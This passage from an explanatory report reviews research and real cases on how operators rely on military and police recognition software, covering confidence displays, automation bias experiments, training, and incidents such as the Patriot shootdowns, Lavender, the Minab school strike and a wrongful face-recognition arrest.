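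Du and colleagues regard 92% as close to the ideal rate for trusting the weaker detector's silence, because that is how often the silence was right. This is debatable. All silent trials look the same from the joystick screen, so the best policy is either to check every time or never to check, depending on how serious it is to miss someone. In this game, a miss lost the player at most five points. Where a miss could lead to deaths, an operator might be right to check every time, which would mean the group with the "best" reliance relied on the detector least appropriately.

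Results may differ across experiments partly because some participants had a second task. According to the 2024 paper on uncrewed vehicles, alarms with several levels of certainty improved performance in experiments where people also had other work to do. The paper contrasts these with experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants only had to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An aid gave the strength of its evidence as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage, but none of these formats improved how people used it. An analyst with time to study one image may therefore gain little from a score that would be valuable to a colleague watching several screens.

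Du and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people reason more accurately with frequencies than with probabilities, so a display could say "13 of 24 alerts were correct" instead of "54%". The count would also show how much evidence there is, since 13 of 24 is a much weaker basis for a decision than 1,300 of 2,400.

### Liking, trust and correct decisions

People can like a display that does not improve their decisions. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (2021), Ingram, Moreton and colleagues showed 74 people, mostly students, 160 pictures labelled by the neural network AlexNet. Half of the labels were wrong, and half of the pictures were cropped and blurred. Participants used four displays. One gave no information about the network's confidence, and the other three showed it as a percentage, a colour, or a bar graph of the five most likely labels.

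When asked for their favourite version, 93% of participants chose one with confidence information, and half chose the bar graph. But average trust in the classifier was between 45 and 47 out of 100 with all four versions, and participants accepted between 45% and 47% of the labels. The bar graph added almost three seconds to the time they spent on each picture.

Half of the labels were wrong, so higher average trust would not have been a good result. A useful display would make people trust right labels more and wrong ones less. Ingram and colleagues looked for this effect and found none, even for the blurred pictures, where they had expected the information to help most.

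The quality of the picture made a much larger difference. Participants accepted 7% of the wrong labels on clear pictures but 31% on unclear ones. They accepted 87% of the right labels on clear pictures and 60% on unclear ones. Some of the difference may be because the objects in the unclear pictures were less familiar. Still, the result fits the soldiers' greater dependence on software for distant figures. Operators need a score more when the image is blurred, but they are also less likely to notice if the score is wrong.

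Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their three groups, although the groups behaved very differently when the detector was silent. In another of the Canadian experiments that Bryant summarises, how participants activated the aid and the form of its response affected their trust but generally not their reliance. Meyers and colleagues add that people who have used only one classifier have nothing to compare it with, so their ratings may not reflect whether it is better or worse than another.

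Reliance can also depend on things other than reliability. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had an aid advise 41 people on detecting targets. The aid was presented as an expert or a novice, with confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. Participants were more willing to follow a highly confident expert. An aid's reputation for expertise can therefore add to the effect of its confidence score, whether or not the reputation is deserved.

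### Warnings only when trust looks misplaced

A display that always shows confidence takes up space and attention even when the operator is using the system well. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose detecting misplaced trust from a person's behaviour and intervening only when it is detected. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, summarises the rule Okamura and Yamada used in a 2020 experiment. The rule compares three probabilities: the system's actual chance of success (P_auto), the person's estimate of that chance (P_trust), and the person's chance of success without the system (P_man).

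Too much trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Too little trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 80% of vehicles without help and believes the software identifies 90%. If fog has reduced the software's true rate to 60%, the analyst would do better alone but keeps accepting its labels, so a warning appears. If the true rate were 85%, no warning would appear, because the analyst would be right to use the software despite overestimating it.

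Okamura and Yamada tested four kinds of cue, and people who received any of them adjusted their trust better than people who received none. That comparison doesn't show whether an occasional cue works better than a display that is always on.

The method also requires a good estimate of the system's current reliability. If the software took this estimate from the classifier's own scores, it would not warn operators when the classifier was overconfident. A warning based on independent evidence, such as poor visibility or test results from similar conditions, would avoid this problem.

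Taylor met the same difficulty when designing displays for pilots whose aircraft could fight a simulated dogfight by itself. One indicator showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position. Another estimated its chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. The pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to compute, and Taylor concluded that the estimate would be useful only if it was reliable. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes down so that people could follow them.

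These are early impressions from pilots and do not measure whether decisions improved. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) also argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to readjust their reliance when a system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other sources.

### What students can show about soldiers

Experiments with students are useful for studying how people handle numbers. Confusing a detection rate with a predictive value is a common error, and there is little reason to expect soldiers to avoid it without training. Researchers can also recruit enough students to detect moderate effects, whereas a sample of twelve expert analysts is too small.

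Studies of civilians are a poor guide to how often soldiers would make a particular mistake. *Leading the Convoy* reports a simulation in which military and civilian participants experienced the same situation differently and made different decisions. The Army's augmented reality experiment suggests one reason. The soldiers' reluctance to call someone an enemy apparently came from their training, so students might not have been reluctant in the first place.

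Expecting danger also affects how people identify targets. In a Canadian simulation that Bryant describes, 28 reservists patrolled a village and decided whom to engage. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies and made slightly more false identifications. Experiments in which students check pictures of cats for a small bonus don't create a comparable expectation of danger.

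More realistic experiments are possible, but they are small. In a Virginia Tech thesis, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that reduced their vision to different degrees. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Such a study can include noise, recoil and time pressure, but not the risk of killing a friendly soldier or being shot.

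Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* that common approaches to trust depend too much on qualitative assessments and on explanations that people read when they are not doing the task. They consider these poorly suited to physical work under time pressure, such as military operations and search and rescue.

The experiments also differ from the field in how often targets appear. In the drone experiment by Du and colleagues, people were present in 30% of the trials, and 78% of the stronger detector's alerts were correct. If people had been present in only 1% of the trials, about 8% of its alerts would have been correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show how operators would treat an alert after a day of rejecting a dozen false alarms for each real one.

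## Why might a trained operator treat an uncertain label as fact?

An operator trained on a target recognition system can still treat an uncertain label as fact. The operator may misunderstand how the software works, misread a probability, trust machines too much, be short of time or be following orders. Several of these causes can contribute to the same mistake, but they need different remedies, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

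### False beliefs about the software

The operator in the CDAO's video example wrongly believes that the classifier can answer "I don't know". Operators can also easily assume that software recognises a vehicle by its overall shape, as a person would, when it may be relying on the surrounding sand. An operator who assumes this will expect errors in fog or at long range, where people also struggle, but not on a clear picture of an unfamiliar vehicle.

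An operator's understanding of a system can also be out of date. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examined accidents involving cars, airliners and air defence systems, and found that users' misunderstandings of the system often contributed, sometimes because it had recently changed. Tesla, for example, sends drivers new software with written notes but no test. During the war in Ukraine, Maven was improved about every six days on average, so what an operator learned about its weaknesses in the first month could be wrong by the third.

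Accident reports can exaggerate the importance of such beliefs, because they leave out operators who had the same false belief and came to no harm. Operators can also correct their beliefs by watching the software work, as soldiers did when they switched off Maven's algorithms because accuracy had fallen. But this requires them to find out which labels were wrong, and an analyst may never learn what a distant vehicle really was.

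### Reading "59 percent likely hostile"

*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion article in War on the Rocks by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a hypothetical soldier whose pocket-sized drone finds three men a kilometre away. An app gives them a 59% chance of being hostile and lets the soldier investigate further, pass the track to a larger drone, or coordinate a strike. Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat 59% as a coin toss and others to treat it as near certainty, ignoring the 41% chance that the men are not hostile.

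Their soldier is invented, and they give no data on how real soldiers read such figures. But there is good data on how officials estimate probabilities themselves. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

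Statements that the officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Using words instead of numbers didn't help, since 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were considering. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions they added up to 110%. If image analysts have the same tendency, they will say yes too readily when asked "Is this a troop transport?" Friedman recommends weighing several possibilities at once, which favours displays that list the rival labels.

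However, these officials were answering quick surveys from their own knowledge, and people who overrate what they know may still interpret a machine's 59% correctly. Professional analysts may also be more careful in their real work. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident.

Even an operator who understands percentages perfectly can also misjudge a label by neglecting the base rate. Eichler and Thompson explain a score of 59% as 59 times out of 100, which is true only if the score is calibrated for the area.

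### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by firing on a bus that the software has labelled a troop transport. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, for example by overlooking a missile launcher that it didn't mark.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that errors of commission were very common in two experiments with 558 people. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them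 that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72% and 65% of the time. After a disagreement, their final answers were right only 54% and 41% of the time.

Participants who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often. This fits the idea that people follow a machine because they think it understands. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, so they may have been justifying what they had done.

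Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble real military procedure, and they tested no military personnel. Participants relied on a faint memory and never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to a robot that claimed to be programmed for the task. An analyst who can replay a video has much less reason to defer to the machine.

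People can also trust machines too little. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted a computer's understanding of right and wrong, even when they agreed with its advice. They may be more willing to trust a machine to recognise trucks. But in target recognition, too little trust can be as dangerous as too much, because an operator who dismisses a correct "bus" label may fire on the bus. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their ship's system before they shot down an airliner.

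### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's by checking features such as the shape of its tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, followed by ten timed rounds. The last five timed rounds allowed less time and hid a feature completely.

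In most of the timed rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. In the high-confidence version, participants read that the adviser "has undergone extensive testing and training" to identify aircraft in these conditions, while in the low-confidence version it was "still undergoing testing and being trained" to do so. These descriptions apply to the adviser in general, so they are closer to a label on the equipment than to a confidence score for each aircraft.

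Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it would have contradicted their first answer only about half the time. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser agreed with, they changed their answer in somewhat under half of the disagreements.

People changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that the AI adviser had undergone extensive testing. Those with below-average trust in AI largely ignored how the adviser was described. A notice that software is still in testing may therefore do little to make operators more careful.

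Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

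The upper end of this curve is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on the index, the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer may also have been reasonable, because many participants had little reason to prefer their own. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

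A separate analysis gives better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis of right and wrong advice covers only the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

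| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the matched public. The 8.5% and 4.6% come from a different set of figures in the paper, which puts the overall rates at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The paper doesn't explain why these overall rates are about half those in the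 table.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret the last row of the table as a sign that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept good advice. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. According to the paper, the analysis counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But it includes 516 easier rounds, and the 236 cadets should have had only about 524 with AI advice in total, so it probably also includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the cadets who "did not follow" correct advice had already given the right answer.

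The lower rate of following wrong advice is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. The cadets were much better at the task, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less. Horowitz and Kahn had found that members of the public with perfect practice scores were similarly sensitive to how the adviser was described. These participants changed their answers about 20% of the time when the AI was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing.

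The difference between the cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy and took the test three years later than the public, when AI tools were more familiar. AI background had no significant effect of its own in this analysis, so the result does not support the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

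Both aircraft experiments may understate the problem in the field. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the software's label first and may never form an independent opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before the AI gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only on request. Either approach would be difficult in a system meant to find objects that nobody has noticed, but the system could still draw a box around a vehicle and let the analyst identify it before showing the label.

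### Time pressure and rare errors

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who supervises armed drones while flying. If a drone rapidly produces a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that a civilian aircraft has been wrongly marked as an enemy. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

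In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They had less time and a worse view in these rounds, so the effect of haste alone is unclear. Relying more on advice can also be sensible when part of the aircraft is hidden.

It is also hard to stay alert for errors when a system rarely makes them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

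A more reliable system can be safer even if its operator is less watchful, but the operator's experience with it can become a danger when the system moves to new conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that one system gets 70 labels in 100 right, and its operator, used to errors, catches 90% of the wrong ones. Three wrong labels get through. Another system gets 98 right, and its operator, who has become less watchful, catches only half of the errors, so one wrong label gets through. If the second system's accuracy drops to 70% in a new theatre and its operator is no more watchful than before, 15 wrong labels in 100 get through.

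### Orders that favour acceptance

An operator may also accept a label because the organisation expects them to. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify aircraft and missiles and fire on them without human input, though a person can stop the attack.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and noted that operators have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. Critics said that the training emphasised rote drills over judgement and taught operators to react quickly and trust the system. In some of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in 2003, a person confirmed a wrong identification. The Navy, by contrast, had several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might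 malfunction.

The comparison shows that similar technology can come with very different instructions. It is weaker evidence that the instructions caused the errors, because the two services had different missions and much of the evidence comes from accident investigations. The Navy's emphasis on human judgement also did not prevent the Vincennes disaster.

Incentives can make an operator more or less likely to accept an uncertain label. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which should make an operator hesitate to approve a strike. But the review procedure can outweigh this hesitation. If accepting a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, an operator with a long queue has a strong reason to accept. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that if senior commanders tell staff, through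 standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, that decision causes the error, and the operator may have no automation bias.

### What training can change

Eichler and Thompson write that, in their experience, the US government often gives operators a highly technical guide but spends little time teaching them how the software works. They propose basic classes in statistics and psychology. They also want units to have "application translators", officers or non-commissioned officers who understand computing and can explain the software, as a mechanic can explain an aircraft to its pilot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and, where appropriate, requalification, which would help operators who learned on an earlier version.

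Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training people to understand what a system can and cannot do, and to reduce automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons also mentions this bias.

In Friedman's surveys, a randomly chosen group of officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a good improvement for two minutes of training, but the trained officials would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250. They took only one survey, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

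About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, and very little came from better judgement of which statements were true. In several experiments on confidence displays, people also became more cautious but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

Operators need feedback on particular cases to learn which labels to doubt. In calibration training, people make estimates, learn how often they were right, and try again. An armed force could do this with recorded images of vehicles whose identity it knows, including some that the software labelled wrongly. Operators might then learn, for example, that the software mislabels long vehicles seen from above. But they would learn only about errors that appear in the recordings, and a new sensor or theatre could produce others.

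Training can correct the false belief that a classifier will signal when it can't identify an object, and teach operators what 59% means, but it can't supply information that the display omits or that nobody has measured.

### Is the operator to blame?

Some errors are clearly the operator's fault. An operator who has clear video of a school bus but approves a strike without watching it has failed to make a basic check. The assurance that a human makes the final decision means little if armed forces don't expect operators to check at least this much.

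According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), older systems such as Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace how an input led to a result, while systems that learn from data do not behave predictably outside the conditions of their training. If even the developers can't predict when a classifier will fail, an operator who sees only its label can't be expected to know. But an operator who has another way to identify the vehicle doesn't need to understand the classifier.

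Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin left out the harder rounds when measuring automation bias, because a hidden feature kept participants from verifying the advice. By the same standard, it would be unfair to accuse an operator of automation bias for believing a wrong label on a blurred thermal image. The operator could refuse to act on any label they can't check, but only if their orders allow it.

Responsibility also depends on which information was missing. If the screen showed 0.40 and nobody had explained what the number meant, the training is mainly at fault. If the system computed 0.40 but the designers left it off the display, they withheld the warning. And if the screen showed 0.95 for labels that were right only 60% of the time, a better-trained operator with the same blurred image would probably have made the same mistake.

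## What do real misidentification cases show?

No publicly documented case fully matches the school bus example. To match it, a case would need a classifier that gave a wrong label with a low score, and an operator who acted on the label without knowing how uncertain it was. The best-documented military cases involve older software or manually entered data, and their published findings give no confidence scores. Police and school cases are easier to trace because the people affected survived and could sue or talk to reporters. An arrest in Michigan after a face recognition search comes closest to the example, although nobody fired a weapon.

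### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. Patriot's computers had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that destroys radars, and the soldiers believed they were defending themselves. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* also describes a second shootdown, in which Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports a third case, in which a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

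MIT Technology Review reported that the Patriot crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for "missile" doesn't show how closely the object matched the description. Patriot also applied fixed criteria, so it may never have computed anything like a confidence score.

The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were part of the problem. Ivor Caplin, then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the misidentification but that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* quotes him on the "wide classification criteria" for these missiles. The rules for opening fire were also too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that failed to identify itself.

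The Tornado carried a transponder that should have answered Patriot's coded query with a signal meaning "friend". FlightGlobal reported that investigators suspected the transponder had lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working normally. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to reach headquarters by radio through another battery. This left them with a poorer picture of the airspace.

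The UK Ministry of Defence's summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes. The phrase probably refers to a battery working on its own, rather than a computer firing by itself, because FlightGlobal connects the autonomous mode with the missing communications equipment.

The American inquiry was less critical of the soldiers. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and that investigators found no negligence. The two inquiries' findings are compatible, because a crew can correctly follow flawed rules.

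The operator in the F/A-18 case had more opportunity to catch the error. He approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report cited by Brookings. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Army's studies of the shootdowns, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are very poor at supervising an automated system and stepping in when it fails.

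The Army had expected heavy missile attacks, but Brookings reports that a Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted only nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Patriots appear to have shot down nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. So about 18% of the objects they destroyed were friendly, although they shot down only one aircraft for every 20,000 or so sorties. Many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot, so the second figure understates the risk to those that did. Even so, the contrast shows the effect of a low base rate. When enemy missiles are rare, friendly aircraft can make up a large share of the objects destroyed even if few sorties end in a shootdown.

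None of the three faults strictly applies, because no confidence score is known, but lost calibration is the closest. Patriot's criteria and the crews' training suited a sky with many missiles, and the label "missile" was less reliable in a sky full of friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reported that the task force concluded Patriot had been given too much autonomy and operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army Research Laboratory called for more effective operator control and a reassessment of how much expertise crews needed.

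The Army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. Operators may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. The manual-mode rule therefore protects an aircraft only if Patriot classifies it correctly, and in 2003 Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

### Lavender

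The main account of the Israeli system Lavender is the journalist Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army then set a threshold, much like the one in Airwars' fictional story, and treated people above it as potential targets, who numbered 37,000 at one stage.

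Lavender marked people whose data resembled that of known militants. According to Abraham's sources, these sometimes included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Officers also moved the threshold, and when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, more of these people appeared on the list.

The officers did know something about Lavender's reliability. Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred labels by hand and found that about 90% were right. The army then approved much wider use. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 people labeled, about 3,700 would not have been militants.

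The 10% error rate is less certain than it looks. If the staff checked a sample of 300 people, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 14% because of sampling error alone. The staff also judged each person using intelligence that could be wrong. And the figure applies only to the threshold in use at the time of the check. If a lower threshold added 10,000 people, of whom 40% were militants, the number of wrong labels would rise from 3,700 to 9,700 and the error rate from 10% to 21%, with no change to the software.

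The human review was often very short. One officer, also quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Abraham's sources said the review was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the militant groups' fighters were men. Such a check would catch a woman on the list, but not a male police officer listed by mistake.

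The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that some software helped organise information about suspected militants, but they disagree about whether officers treated its output as a lead or as a decision.

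It isn't possible to say which of the three faults applies to Lavender, because no public inquiry has settled the question and no published record links a named victim to a particular score. Unreported uncertainty is plausible if officers saw names without scores. But if Abraham's sources are right, the army knew that about one label in ten was wrong and accepted it, so ignorance of the average error rate was not the problem.

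### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of how the school became a target. It relies on anonymous officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation.

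Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. In March, UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission later cited the local prosecutor's April count of 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai.

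The error was already in the US military's main targeting database, which still classified the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Nobody has reported that image recognition software labelled the school a military building. The land had once been part of a Guard compound, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017. By 2018 there were brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

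An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late.

It is less clear which images the targeting staff used. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old and didn't show the school. Images that old would date from about 2019, when the painted walls and pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported or less detailed than the commercial ones, or the staff may have failed to recognise what they saw.

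The role of AI is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the mistake was human. They said analysts missed the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. An internet search would have found the school. The sources also said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a target list for years.

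The officials in the Los Angeles Times account blame people too, but they say some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too much on the Maven Smart System. The site was entered into Maven under its old classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The officials could not explain why some staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

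These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to correct the record, Maven helped to process it quickly, and some users assumed there was a check that nobody had promised them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently chose to attack a school.

None of the three faults applies to Minab, because there was no recognition score to hide, inflate or misread. But some staff at Central Command apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was current. The operator in the CDAO's video example made a similar mistake, expecting the classifier to output "I don't know" when it was uncertain. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

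More people might also have helped. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site, though the officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts. Software might have helped too. Albergotti's sources said reviewers who noticed something odd would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, but it was unclear whether anyone had.

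The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. For months, officials had described the report as nearly complete. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

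The UN mission has published the only official findings. It concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, the mission also determined that the school was the intended point of impact. That finding rules out a missile that was aimed at the base next door and strayed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

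### A correct detection in Syria

Software can contribute to a wrongful strike even when its label is right. In October 2019, US special forces raided the home of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. US aircraft fired on an approaching van, killing two of the three men inside. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost part of his right arm. He said they were farm workers going home from an olive press.

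*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven had detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. This detail first appeared in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. The object was a vehicle, and the disputed identification was the human judgement that the men inside were hostile.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) shows how weak the evidence for that judgement was. The military's review said the men had ignored warning shots, but the shots landed only 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. Even at 15 miles per hour, that gave the driver two or three seconds to react on a dark road. A pilot thought a second explosion meant there were weapons on board, but the review could not establish what had exploded.

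The review was 14 pages long, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, and concluded that no civilians had been harmed. NPR's account of it doesn't mention AI. If Manson's reporting is right, Maven drew attention to the van when troops expected enemies but did not identify who was inside, so even a perfectly calibrated score for "vehicle" would not have helped.

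### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of known faces. The software usually returns a ranked list of candidates with a similarity score for each. A search without a minimum score returns the most similar faces even when the right person isn't in the database, like a classifier with no "none of these" option.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. In *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a New York Times article, Kashmir Hill (2020) traced the error. The Michigan State Police had searched a database of 49 million photographs for a match to a still from the shop's security video. According to Hill, the examiner would have seen two rows of candidates, from two algorithms, with confidence scores. The examiner sent Detroit police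 a report that presented one of the candidates, Williams, as an investigative lead.

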